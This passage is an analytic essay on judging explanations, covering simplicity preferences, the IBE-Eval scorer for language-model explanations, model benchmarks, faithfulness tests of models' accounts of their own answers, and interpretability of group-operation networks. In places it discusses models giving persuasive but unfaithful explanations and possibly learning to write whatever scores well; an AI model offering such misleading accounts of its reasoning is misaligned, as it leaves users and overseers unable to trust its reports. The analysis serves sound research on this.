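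The error would matter for inference to the best explanation because ad hoc hypotheses have very narrow latent scope, meaning that they make very few unchecked predictions. Someone who marks an explanation down for its unchecked predictions therefore favours the kind of hypothesis Thagard warned against over one that could soon gain in consilience.

### Preferences for complex explanations

Everyday explanations are usually longer than "Treda has Tritchet's syndrome". In 2017 psychologists took 24 explanations from a Reddit forum where people ask for easy answers to hard questions, including some about history, law and public health, and had 235 participants rate one each. Explanations that seemed more complex tended to be rated higher in quality, with a correlation of 0.49 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The correlation between quality and the number of root causes was 0.64.

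Good explanations may simply tend to include more causes, so the team ran another experiment with 90 people. For each of six questions, such as why China's population kept growing under the one-child policy, they wrote two explanations that gave different causes and joined them to make a third. On average, people rated the joined version higher than the separate ones for all six questions.

Participants rated how good an explanation was but had no way to check its claims, so their ratings do not show that the more complex explanations were more likely to be true. One of the explanations of China's growth cited a falling death rate, although the death rate had risen slightly since the policy began. The quality ratings also correlated strongly (0.79) with how well written the explanations seemed.

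The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differ. Treda's diseases always cause their symptoms, so once one disease explains the symptoms, adding a second doesn't improve the explanation. A single cause rarely guarantees a historical event, so mentioning another makes the event less surprising. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, describe this as a conflict between two rules of thumb, that simple explanations tend to have higher prior probabilities and that complex ones often fit the data better. The physician deciding whether to assume a second disease to explain a rash faced the same conflict, but she had the numbers she needed to resolve it.

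Later studies support the idea that the preference for simple explanations depends on the task. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults preferred simple explanations most strongly when choosing between one cause and two causes of two independent effects, as in Lombrozo's experiments. The preference was modest when two causes had to work together to produce one effect, and it reversed for another causal structure. Zemla and colleagues (2023) found in five experiments that people care less about simplicity when an explanation describes how its causes produce their effects. In research reported in Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions*, 2,820 participants preferred simple causes when they had no statistics about how reliable or common the causes were, but the preference often shrank or reversed when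 they had such statistics.

The claim that people prefer simple explanations is too crude to support Thagard's criteria, because the kind of explanation people want depends on whether they are trying to identify a cause or to understand how something came about.

### Miller's proposal

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed that AI systems that explain themselves should take account of what people look for in an explanation. His survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reviews social science research for this purpose. It lists probability, simplicity, generality and coherence with prior beliefs as the most important criteria people use to evaluate explanations, and draws on Thagard's seven principles for the last three.

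The proposal is attractive because a useful explanation has to leave things out. A complete list of the calculations that led a neural network to answer "pneumonia" would be perfectly faithful, but no doctor could use it. It makes sense to consider what doctors can understand and want to know when deciding what to omit.

Miller takes Thagard's principles of coherence to mean that people more readily accept explanations consistent with what they already believe. Thagard's theory, however, gives priority only to observations, not to a reader's existing beliefs. The difference matters when those beliefs are wrong. If a doctor assumes that the model reasons as doctors do, the explanation "the crackling in her chest decided it" will cohere with the doctor's beliefs, even if the crackling had no effect on the model's output.

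The experiments suggest other ways satisfying explanations could mislead her. Suppose the model's answer depended on the crackling, the word "smoker" and the length of the notes. An explanation that mentions only the crackling has one cause instead of three, and if she behaves like Lombrozo's participants, she may prefer it even when she has seen evidence for the other two. She may also find "the model relies on chest sounds in every patient" less satisfying than "chest sounds decided it this time", because the first has a wider latent scope and covers answers she hasn't seen. But the general claim is more useful to a researcher, who can test it by changing the chest sounds in other patients' notes.

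Miller's proposal is therefore much safer as advice on presentation than as a test of truth. If researchers have several faithful explanations of an answer, they can reasonably give the doctor the one she will find clearest. But her preference is very weak evidence of which explanations are faithful. The same problem arises when researchers use human ratings to check an automatic score for explanations, as with IBE-Eval, a method for scoring what language models write.

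### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

A doctor may care less about why a model predicted pneumonia than about whether the patient has it. An explanation helps her judge this if it makes her more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones. To test whether it does, researchers have to give people right and wrong answers, with and without explanations, and record which answers they accept. Asking people how satisfying they find an explanation can't show whether it has this effect.

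They also have to report the right and wrong answers separately. Imagine a model that gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, with these results:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 60 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Correct decisions in total | 70 of 100 | 78 of 100 |

A correct decision here means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. The explanations raise the total from 70 to 78, but only because the model is usually right and they persuade people to agree with it. Users now accept nine wrong answers in ten, up from half. If the model gave 40 right answers and 60 wrong ones, and people accepted each kind at the same rates as before, correct decisions would fall from 60 without explanations to 44 with them.

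An unconvincing explanation can also be valuable. Suppose the model answered "pneumonia" because the notes came from a hospital that treats many pneumonia patients. A faithful explanation would mention the hospital, and the doctor would rightly find that a poor reason and look at the patient again. If the developers had trained the model to give explanations that doctors rate highly, it might have mentioned the crackling instead, and she would have had less reason to check.

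## Scoring the explanations that language models write

If readers' preferences are weak evidence of truth, a program that scores explanations by other features might do better. *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models* (Dalal, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) presents such a program, IBE-Eval, and cites both of Thagard's papers among the program's sources. IBE-Eval scores explanations of everyday events, such as why a balloon expanded, rather than explanations of why a model answered as it did.

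### How IBE-Eval works

The questions come from two collections, COPA and E-CARE. Each question describes an event and offers two possible causes or two possible effects, only one of which is correct. In one of them, a balloon expanded, and the possible causes are "I blew into it" and "I pricked it". IBE-Eval then works as follows:

1. A language model writes an explanation for each answer. The explanation is a chain of if-then sentences that leads from a premise ("I blew into it") to a conclusion ("The balloon expanded"), with the assumption behind each sentence.
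2. Other programs give each explanation five scores.
3. A formula combines the five scores into one number, and IBE-Eval picks the answer whose explanation has the higher number.

The five scores are:

- **Consistency** is 1 if the premise p and the explanation E together imply the conclusion c, written p ∪ E ⊨ c, and 0 if they don't. GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, translates the sentences into Prolog, a programming language for logic, and a Prolog program looks for a proof.
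- **Proof depth** is the number of if-then rules that the proof uses: Depth = |R|.
- **Concept drift** is the number of nouns in the explanation that appear in neither the premise nor the conclusion: Drift = |Noun_E − (Noun_p ∪ Noun_c)|. Depth and drift together stand for simplicity.
- **Coherence** is the average strength of the steps. For each step sᵢ, a smaller language model estimates how strongly the "if" part supports the "then" part and how strongly it contradicts it. ES(sᵢ) is the first estimate minus the second, and for n steps, Coherence = (1/n) Σᵢ ES(sᵢ).
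- **Uncertainty** measures hedging, such as "may" and "probably". It is U(A) + U(S), where U(A) is the hedging in the assumptions and U(S) the hedging in the closing summary. (The main text of the paper adds up the assumptions' scores, which would count against long explanations, but the algorithm in its appendix averages them.)

The last step is a linear model:

θ(E) = β₀ + β₁ Consistency + β₂ Depth + β₃ Drift + β₄ Coherence + β₅ Uncertainty

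To find the weights, Dalal and colleagues labelled explanations of right answers 1 and explanations of wrong answers 0 on a set of training questions, then fitted the model to those labels. IBE-Eval therefore has the weights that Thagard declined to give in 1978. But these weights were chosen because they best separated right from wrong answers to short questions about everyday causes, so nobody should expect them to suit a choice between theories of light.

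### Scoring the balloon

For "I blew into it", the paper gives a two-step explanation: if someone blows into a balloon, it can inflate, and if the balloon inflates, it can expand. For "I pricked it", suppose the model writes that if someone pricks a balloon, air may rush through the hole; if air rushes through the hole, the rubber could stretch; and if the rubber stretches, the balloon could expand. The table counts nouns only in the if-then sentences, and the strengths of the steps are invented.

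| Score | "I blew into it" | "I pricked it" |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 1 | 1 |
| Depth | 2 | 3 |
| Drift | 0 | 3 (air, hole, rubber) |
| Coherence | (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85 | (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.50 |
| Uncertainty | Lower | Higher |

Blowing wins on every score except consistency, where the two tie.

The Prolog rules in this system allow only one name per statement, so the printed proof for blowing has to establish "expanded_balloon(me)", which literally means that the speaker is an expanded balloon. This does no harm here, but it shows that the proof checks only whether each step's label matches the next one's, not whether any claim about balloons is true.

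### Results

Dalal and colleagues tested explanations from GPT-3.5 and from two versions of Meta's Llama 2, with 13 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used COPA's test questions and 500 questions from E-CARE. The table shows the percentage of questions each method answered correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

| Method | COPA, GPT-3.5 | COPA, Llama 13B | COPA, Llama 7B | E-CARE, GPT-3.5 | E-CARE, Llama 13B | E-CARE, Llama 7B |
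|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency alone | 51 | 52 | 55 | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| Depth alone | 67 | 53 | 63 | 66 | 56 | 54 |
| Drift alone | 67 | 63 | 58 | 66 | 57 | 57 |
| Coherence alone | 66 | 66 | 56 | 56 | 57 | 59 |
| Uncertainty alone | 70 | 65 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 60 |
| All five (IBE-Eval) | 77 | 74 | 70 | 74 | 70 | 73 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 59 | 47 | 63 | 43 | 61 | 52 |
| Human judges | 95 | 100 | 91 | 90 | 91 | 92 |

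Combining the scores helped in every column. Dalal and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 which of the two explanations was more plausible. IBE-Eval did much better than GPT-3.5, which did worse than guessing in two columns.

The human judges did far better than both IBE-Eval and GPT-3.5. They were two of the paper's authors, and they saw only 100 pairs of explanations, fewer than 20 per column on average, so the perfect score in one column means little. IBE-Eval's choices correlated with theirs at 0.64, compared with 0.31 for GPT-3.5's. This adds less support for IBE-Eval than it seems to, because the judges nearly always picked the explanation of the right answer, and any method that often finds right answers will tend to agree with them.

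Some of the questions don't involve inference to the best explanation. Someone who predicts that a punched stack of blocks will scatter, for example, isn't explaining something that has already happened. On COPA, the method was more accurate for effects than for causes with GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama, so its overall accuracy with those two models overstates how well it infers explanations. Dalal and colleagues suggest that causes are harder because an event usually has many more possible causes than effects.

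### Why valid proofs barely helped

Consistency was nearly useless because the models wrote valid chains about equally often for right and wrong answers. Anyone who can choose the premises can prove almost anything. For example, the premise "If someone pricks a balloon, it expands" gives a valid one-step proof that a pricked balloon expands. The bare hypothetico-deductive method has the same weakness, which is why it allows the hollow moon hypothesis.

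The models needed more material to argue for a wrong answer. On average, those explanations had about 6 per cent more depth and 10 per cent more drift, which is why the two simplicity scores helped where the proof did not. But IBE-Eval sets depth to 0 when it finds no proof, so an explanation that fails altogether looks simpler on this score than one that works. The weight on consistency has to make up for that.

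A preference for short proofs could also reward explanations that only restate the question. Dalal and colleagues found that about 2 per cent of explanations did this, and that choosing one of them caused less than 0.1 per cent of IBE-Eval's errors.

The link between good scores and right answers may not be the evidence Lipton needed for his view that better explanations are more likely to be true. The experiment does count failures as well as successes, which nobody has done for the history of science. But the models had probably learned from their training text that blowing into balloons makes them expand, which could explain why they wrote about it briefly and confidently. Their brevity would then be a sign of what they had already learned about the answer, and simple explanations need not be truer in general. Hedging, the strongest predictor overall, is a sign of how confident a writer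 is, not an explanatory virtue.

### What the scores leave out

Thagard meant explanatory coherence for questions such as how a jury should decide between conflicting accounts of a crime. A jury may have fingerprints, an alibi and a motive to explain, and one account may explain more of them than another. A COPA question gives only one event to explain, so neither answer can be broader. IBE-Eval doesn't score breadth or analogy. Its "coherence" is also much narrower than Thagard's, because it covers only the steps within one explanation, not how well that explanation fits with anything else. Dalal and colleagues list the power to unify facts among the criteria that would be hard to add.

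The simplicity scores also differ from Thagard's, which counted only special assumptions against a theory. Depth counts every step and drift counts every new noun, so an explanation of how air pressure stretches rubber would score worse than "blowing inflates it", although the first explains more.

IBE-Eval doesn't check facts, and Dalal and colleagues found explanations that were logically consistent but false. The coherence score is low for some of these, but it is an average, so strong steps can offset a bad one. If the model added three truisms of strength 0.9 to the explanation of pricking, the explanation's coherence would rise from 0.50 to (1.5 + 2.7) / 6 = 0.70, even though it still contained the false step.

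The scores also don't measure whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning. The model writes an explanation for each of the two answers, so at least one explanation supports an answer the model would not have given. Dalal and colleagues hoped such features would help assess a model's reasoning process, but IBE-Eval would give the same text the same score however the model had reached its answer.

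A later method, GEAR, comes a little closer to measuring breadth. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on abduction in language models, describes how GEAR scores sets of hypotheses for consistency, diversity and how well they generalise. Researchers have also used these scores to train models. That seems risky, because a model can learn to write whatever scores well, and even if high scores went with right answers before training, they may not afterwards.

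### Results for newer models

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are long superseded. Salimi and colleagues tested eleven newer models, up to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and asked each to choose an answer directly. On E-CARE, GPT-5.4 was right 88.0 per cent of the time, while people averaged 92.0 per cent. Even the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, reached 78.6 per cent, which is more than IBE-Eval achieved with any of the older models. For anyone who only wants the right answer, asking a newer model seems to work better than scoring an older model's explanations, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different samples of questions.

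The newer models did much less well on long stories. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | People, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-CARE (everyday causes and effects) | 87.4 | 88.0 | 92.0 |
| ART (what links two events in a short story) | 87.2 | 87.2 | 91.4 |
| True Detective (long mysteries) | 39.7 | 42.9 | 47.0 |
| MuSR (murder stories) | 68.0 | 60.8 | 92.1 |

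GPT-5.4 did worse than the older GPT-4o on the murder stories. The long mysteries are hard for people too, although the best human solvers get more than 80 per cent right.

All four tests supply a list of answers that contains the right one, so none of them can produce a bad lot. In the survey's medical test, when GPT-5.4 ranked diagnoses it was given, the right disease was among its top three for 98.7 per cent of patients. When it had to come up with the diagnoses itself, the figure was 63.0 per cent. Strict matching of disease names may have lowered the second figure somewhat. But if the true disease is on the model's own list only 63 per cent of the time, even a perfect ranking of that list would put a false diagnosis first for more than a third of patients.

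Salimi and colleagues also had models explain surprising outcomes in their own words. GPT-5.4's explanations beat improved versions of crowd workers' explanations 61.5 per cent of the time, up from 33.0 per cent for GPT-4o. A language model judged the comparisons, so a win means only that the judge preferred the explanation. On ProofWriter, where the model has to supply a missing fact that makes a conclusion provable, GPT-5.4 succeeded only 21.5 per cent of the time.

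### Whether language models infer or only seem to

In *Can ChatGPT Make Explanatory Inferences?*, Thagard (2024) set out benchmarks for creating and evaluating explanatory hypotheses and tested OpenAI's ChatGPT against them. He concluded that ChatGPT can do both in many domains, though only with words and images. He also rejected claims that such models are incapable of causal reasoning, explanation and understanding.

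In *AI Boom or Doom?*, a draft book, Thagard (2026) recalls that in 2021 he rated the leading AI systems low on intelligence and thought filling in the gaps would probably take centuries. "I have never been so wrong so fast," he writes. But he says that the models' representations and processes differ from those of human minds.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, take the opposite view. They argue that language models have an "abductive appearance" but make no abductive inferences. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

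1. In training, a language model learns how probable each next piece of text is, given the text before it.
2. It answers a question by choosing one likely piece after another.
3. People's writing is full of explanations, so the likely continuations often look like explanations.
4. At no point does the model test a hypothesis against the world.
5. Therefore, the model produces text that resembles explanatory inference without making any.

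If someone asks who first walked on the moon, a language model writes "Neil Armstrong" because those words usually follow such a question. A model trained only on astrology would likewise write plausible text about astrology.

Floridi and colleagues are right that fluent explanations can come from bad sources. But a person who had read only astrology would also explain things astrologically, and she might reason carefully from what she had read. The example shows that her conclusions would be unreliable, not that she made no inferences.

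The fourth step is true of a model that only writes text, but inference doesn't require testing. The person in the kitchen inferred the midnight snack without checking anything. A lack of testing is a good reason to trust a conclusion less, whether a person or a model reached it.

The first two steps are less decisive than they look. Floridi and colleagues accept that a Bayesian network, which computes the most probable disease from a patient's symptoms, is effectively inferring to the best explanation. So working with probabilities doesn't rule out such inference. They think a language model differs because its probabilities are about words rather than diseases. But suppose a model has to continue an unfamiliar detective story at the point where the detective names the murderer. To give the right name a high probability, it may have to compare in some way how well the suspects fit the clues.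 We can't tell whether it does this just from the fact that it outputs probabilities for words.

Some research suggests that models use evidence poorly. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, reports that models given more feedback on earlier attempts got worse at a task. One would expect a reasoner who was comparing hypotheses with the results to get better.

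Salimi and colleagues take a position in between. They define abduction as proposing hypotheses and then selecting one, which researchers can test using only a model's output. But they warn that higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean genuine explanatory inference. One study they survey found abduction the easiest of the three main kinds of reasoning for language models, while another found that models often struggle with it even when they are good at deduction.

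Much of the dispute depends on what "inference" means. If it means producing and ranking explanations well enough to reach good conclusions, Thagard seems to be right, at least for short questions. If it means a process that compares rival hypotheses, right answers can't show that a model is using one. The same is true of people, as Aizawa argued about the walker who sees footprints on a beach. To show that a model compares hypotheses, researchers would need evidence about what happens inside it.

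### Whether training favours lovely explanations

Chacón Sartori argues more specifically that language models learn to give explanations that are, in Lipton's terms, lovely rather than likely, because developers train them to write text that people find compelling. This is plausible, especially for models trained on human ratings.

Chacón Sartori's experiments instead had a model make repeated changes to a computer system and explain what each change would do. In one task, the model tried to make programs run faster and could see only rough measurements of the processor's activity. In the other, it adjusted a neural network's training settings and could see directly how the training was going. He recorded how often a change improved the result and how often the measurements moved as the model had predicted in its explanation.

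| Task | Change improved the result | Explanation matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Adjusting a network's training | 60% | 90% |

In one run of the first task, the model wrote that its changes would reduce cache misses, which occur when a processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program became up to 1.3 per cent faster, but the rate of cache misses barely changed from 22.2 per cent, so the improvement must have had another cause. In the second task, the model correctly diagnosed why training had become unstable, but its remedy left the network's error about 50 per cent higher.

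The 41 per cent figure is a good reason not to trust an explanation just because the advice that came with it worked. It doesn't show that training favours loveliness, because Chacón Sartori didn't measure how lovely the explanations were or compare models with different training. He treated all the explanations as equally coherent, since the required format forced the model to connect its observations, hypothesis and action.

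The 90 per cent result counts against the general claim, since explanations matched the measurements well when the model could see what was happening. The poor result in the first task may come mainly from missing information. The two tasks also differ in other ways, such as the number of settings to choose from, and Chacón Sartori acknowledges that his matching rates could be off by 10 to 15 percentage points.

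In IBE-Eval's easy questions, too, the simpler and more coherent explanations tended to belong to the right answers, so the lovely explanation was usually the likely one. A proper test would compare how satisfying and how accurate one model's explanations were before and after its developers trained it on human ratings. If the training made them more satisfying but no more accurate, that would be evidence for Chacón Sartori's claim. The same test would be useful for another proposal in the survey by Salimi and colleagues, to reward models in training for explanatory virtues. Unless the reward also depends on truth, this could produce the tendency Chacón Sartori describes.

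### Measuring how faithful a model's own account is

So far the explanations have been about balloons, diseases and computer programs. To find out whether a model's account of its own answer is faithful, researchers can check whether the account predicts what the model does in other cases. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls this counterfactual simulatability. The steps are these:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
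2. Someone reads the explanation and predicts how the model will answer related questions.
3. The researchers put those questions to the model and count how often the predictions were right.

An explanation's simulation precision is the share of these predictions that are correct. In the paper's example, someone asks OpenAI's GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answers yes, and explains that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to treat other pork dishes in Morocco the same way, but its answer to the related question in the example contradicts that expectation. The explanation is sensible and its claims about Morocco are true, but it is a poor guide to how GPT-4 answers related questions.

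The doctor can use this method too. Suppose the model writes that it answered "pneumonia" because of the crackling in the patient's chest. The doctor can remove the crackling from ten patients' notes and predict that the answer will change each time. If it changes in only three cases, the precision is 0.3, and the crackling probably mattered less than the explanation implied.

This approach treats unchecked predictions as a strength, though people tend to mark them down. If an explanation also covers answers that nobody had seen when the model gave the explanation, it gains what Thagard called dynamic consilience. The approach uses his criteria better than IBE-Eval does, because the facts to be explained are the model's own answers and researchers can collect as many of them as they like.

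High precision can still be misleading. If the model answers "pneumonia" for nearly every patient, a reader could predict its answers without any explanation, so researchers need to compare predictions made with and without the explanation. An explanation can also predict well while naming the wrong cause. For example, doctors who hear crackling may also write longer notes, so a model that responds to the length of the notes will seem to respond to the crackling. Changing one feature at a time helps separate these effects, but only for the features researchers think to change.

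## Comparing explanations of a network's internal workings

Changing a patient's notes can show which features affect a model's answer, but not how the model reaches it. To find that out, researchers have to examine the model's internal calculations. They can read and change any number inside a neural network, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. Yet two teams that examined networks of the same design, trained on the same task, published different explanations of how the networks work.

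### Two explanations of the same network

The network's task was to combine two rearrangements of five items, such as cards in a row. There are 120 ways to rearrange five items, and making one rearrangement after another has the same effect as a single one of the 120. The network received two rearrangements, scored each of the 120 possible answers, and output the answer with the highest score. The 120 rearrangements form a group called S₅. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into another member, and every member has an inverse that undoes it.

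Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained the network's calculation as matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers that can describe a movement in space, such as a rotation. Multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for both movements together. On their account, the network combines the rearrangements a and b as follows:

1. It turns a and b into matrices, ρ(a) and ρ(b).
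2. It multiplies them to get the matrix of the combined rearrangement, ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, it multiplies ρ(ab) by the matrix that undoes c and adds up the numbers on the diagonal of the result. The total is highest when c = ab, because the two matrices then cancel out.

In the S₅ network they analysed most closely, this account explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the scores with only two sets of matrices. When they kept only that part of the scores, the network's error on new examples fell by 70 per cent, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise.

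*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gave an explanation that involves no matrix multiplication. A coset here is a set of rearrangements that all move one card to the same position, such as all those that move the card in position 2 to position 4. Each neuron deals with one fact about the combined rearrangement, such as whether it moves the card in position 2 to position 5.

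If the first rearrangement moves the card in position 2 to position 4, the combined one takes it to position 5 only if the second rearrangement moves position 4 to position 5. So the neuron needs two numbers, one that depends on where the first rearrangement sends position 2 and one that depends on which position the second sends to 5. The numbers cancel when the positions match, and the neuron stays off. When they don't match, the neuron can switch on and raise the scores of all answers that don't move the card from 2 to 5. Every active neuron of this kind raises the right answer's score, but only some of them raise the score of any given wrong answer.

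### How Wu and colleagues compared them

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied the same task in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* and concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had left the multiplication step as a black box. Stander and colleagues had not specified the weights precisely enough, since many choices of weights make the two numbers cancel when they should, but some of those choices would give wrong answers.

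The missing link between the matrix account and the coset account was a set of five evenly spaced arrows in four-dimensional space. The matrix for a rearrangement reorders these arrows exactly as the rearrangement reorders the five cards. If a neuron's input depends only on what the matrix does to one arrow, it depends only on where one card goes, so the same neurons fit both accounts. The full mechanism needs a neuron for every ordered pair of arrows, or 5 × 5 = 25 neurons.

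This explanation also accounts for a puzzling finding by Chughtai and colleagues, that networks learn one set of 4 × 4 matrices more often than another set of the same size. Wu and colleagues point out that the matrices learned less often need at least ten arrows, and therefore 100 neurons instead of 25. In Thagard's terms, their explanation is more consilient than the earlier ones because it explains another class of facts without a special assumption.

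Wu and colleagues then tested the explanations with a method called compact proofs. The idea is that people who understand how a network works should be able to prove that it gets most answers right without trying every input. They write a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation of them, and returns a percentage of inputs that the network is guaranteed to get right. The program must never return more than the true percentage, even if the explanation is false. It works roughly like this:

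1. Build an idealised network that does exactly what the explanation claims.
2. For each input, calculate the smallest lead that the right answer could have in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the largest amount by which the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones in a way that reduces this lead.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the difference.

If the right answer leads by 5 points and the difference is at most 3, the real network must also get that input right. If the difference could be 6, the input doesn't count towards the guarantee, although the network may well get it right.

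Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. Testing a network on all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements took 2.20 seconds on average and showed that the networks were 100 per cent accurate. A proof based on the new explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4 per cent accuracy on average. The guarantee was close to 100 per cent for about half of the networks and 0 for the others. Many of those with a guarantee of 0 did not fit the explanation, for instance because they lacked neurons for some pairs of arrows. The coset explanation guaranteed 0 per cent for every network, and the team could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix explanation either.

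The high guarantees are strong evidence for the new explanation, because a false explanation can't push the figure above its true value. The zeros are much weaker evidence against the older ones, because somebody has to translate an informal explanation into a program. Wu and colleagues, who had their own explanation to defend, wrote the program for the coset account, and they admit that it may have been too pessimistic.

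Stander and colleagues had supported their coset account in a more usual way, by altering parts of the network and checking what happened. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which the account cannot be true, and the results went in the same direction. The interventions can therefore support a false explanation, as the bare hypothetico-deductive method can.

Anyone ranking the two original explanations in 2023 would have been choosing from a bad lot, because both were incomplete. The later, better explanation kept something from each.

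### The Explanatory Virtues Framework

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, begin with this dispute. They call the two mechanisms "mutually inconsistent" and argue that researchers need systematic criteria for choosing between such explanations. (Jaburi is also one of the authors who reconciled the two.) An explanation first has to meet four conditions to count as a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability:

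- **Model-level:** it is about the network itself. "The model said pneumonia because of a fluke in the random choice of words" may be true, but it is about how people run the network.
- **Ontic:** it refers to things that really exist in the network.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** it gives a step-by-step chain from cause to behaviour. Ice cream sales can help to predict shark attacks, because both rise in hot weather, but they are not part of such a chain.
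- **Falsifiable:** it makes predictions that could turn out wrong.

These conditions leave a lot in. A complete record of every multiplication the network performs meets all four, though nobody would learn much from reading it. To judge how good a valid explanation is, Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on four traditions:

- From the Bayesian tradition they take accuracy, precision and prior probability, along with the finer division into descriptiveness, co-explanation, power and unification that Wojtowicz and DeDeo proposed.
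- From Kuhn they take his five values.
- From the physicist David Deutsch they take the idea that a good explanation is hard to vary, as well as Karl Popper's demand for falsifiability, which Deutsch built on.
- From Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim they take the "nomological" virtue of appealing to general laws.

They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations. They define a virtue as a property that reliably indicates truth, the claim that Voltaire's objection puts in doubt. They refer readers to a book by the philosopher Samuel Schindler for a detailed defence of that claim.

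Fruitfulness is how well an explanation predicts data that wasn't available when it was developed. It is P(x_I | E), the probability of the new data x_I given the explanation E. Accuracy is the same quantity for the data the explanation was fitted to.

#### Hard-to-varyness

An explanation is easy to vary if people could change its details without making its predictions worse. Deutsch's example is the Greek myth that winter comes because Demeter grieves while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld. The myth is falsifiable, since it wrongly implies that winter comes to the whole earth at once. But a different goddess with a different sorrow would explain winter equally well. The modern explanation, that the earth's axis is tilted, has no details that could be replaced in this way.

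Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this into a formula. An explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is its accuracy and k(E) its complexity. "Local" means that no small edit would give a higher score. Suppose an explanation is 30 bits long and its log accuracy is −10, so it scores −40. Adding an exception for an awkward case costs 8 bits and raises the log accuracy by only 3, for a score of −45. Deleting a clause saves 5 bits but lowers the log accuracy by 6, for a score of −41. If every other small edit also lowers the score, the explanation is hard to vary.

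If an explanation's prior probability halves with each extra bit of complexity, this score is the logarithm of prior times likelihood, so the formula has a clear meaning as a form of Bayes' rule. But many incompatible explanations can be hard to vary at the same time, because each only has to score higher than its own close variants. The formula also doesn't capture Deutsch's point unless ties count against an explanation, since swapping Demeter for a goddess with an equally long name leaves the score unchanged. But if ties do count, the tilted-axis explanation becomes easy to vary too, since a word in it can be replaced with an equally long synonym.

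#### Three measures of simplicity

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures, all of which are better when lower:

- **Parsimony** is the number of entities in the explanation.
- **Conciseness** is its description length, the number of bits needed to write it down given what the reader already knows.
- **Complexity**, or K-complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it.

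Suppose one explanation of a network with 1,024 neurons involves 100 neurons scattered at random, and another involves every second neuron, 512 in all. The first is more parsimonious. It is also more concise if both have to list their neurons by number. Each number takes 10 bits, so the lists take 1,000 and 5,120 bits. But the second explanation has the lower K-complexity, because a very short program can print every second number, while a program for the scattered neurons needs several hundred bits.

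Conciseness seems the most practical of the three measures of simplicity, because parsimony counts a simple entity the same as a complicated one and no general method can compute K-complexity. But conciseness depends on the language of description, and a language with a phrase for "every second neuron" would reverse the result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that it is still an open question how to measure an explanation's simplicity.

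#### Comparison with Thagard's criteria

Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't cite Thagard. Their closest connection to him is through Wojtowicz and DeDeo, whose article has "consilience" in its title. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's list of criteria still overlaps with Thagard's, though less than the vocabulary suggests.

| Thagard | Nearest virtue in the framework | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Unification, co-explanation | The framework uses probabilities, not classes of facts |
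| Breadth gained over time | Fruitfulness | Any new data counts, even more of the same kind |
| Few special assumptions | Hard-to-varyness | Thagard compares assumptions one class of facts at a time |
| Analogy | None | Prior probability and general laws come closest |

None of the three simplicity measures corresponds to Thagard's, which concerns special assumptions. An appendix to the framework comes closer by measuring how ad hoc an added hypothesis H is as P(H) − P(H | E, B), where E is the original explanation and B is background theory. H is ad hoc to the extent that E and B make it less probable. The hypothesis that phlogiston has negative weight does badly because it conflicts with the background belief that matter is heavy, whereas the hypothesis that Neptune exists does not, because Newton's theory neither favoured nor opposed it. Thagard's own test could distinguish these two hypotheses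 only after later research.

Thagard's list has no counterpart to the framework's criteria of precision, consistency and a causal mechanism. The framework would benefit from a criterion like Thagard's analogy. Earlier research had found that networks trained to add numbers on a 113-hour clock work by combining rotations, and Chughtai and colleagues showed that this is a special case of their matrix account. This was a reason to take their account seriously, because the older networks were similar and had learned a similar task.

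### Rating four methods

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply their explanatory virtues to four interpretability methods. They use a rubric to rate each method good, moderate or poor on each virtue, according to how far researchers who use the method take that virtue into account. The ratings are Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own judgements, and they don't report whether other people using the rubric would agree. They also never score the two explanations of the S₅ network against each other, which was the problem they started from.

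**Clustering** sorts inputs, or the network's internal activity, into groups and predicts the network's behaviour on a new input from a typical member of its group. It is falsifiable, and using fewer groups makes it simpler. But it does not explain how the network produces its answers, so it fails the causal condition.

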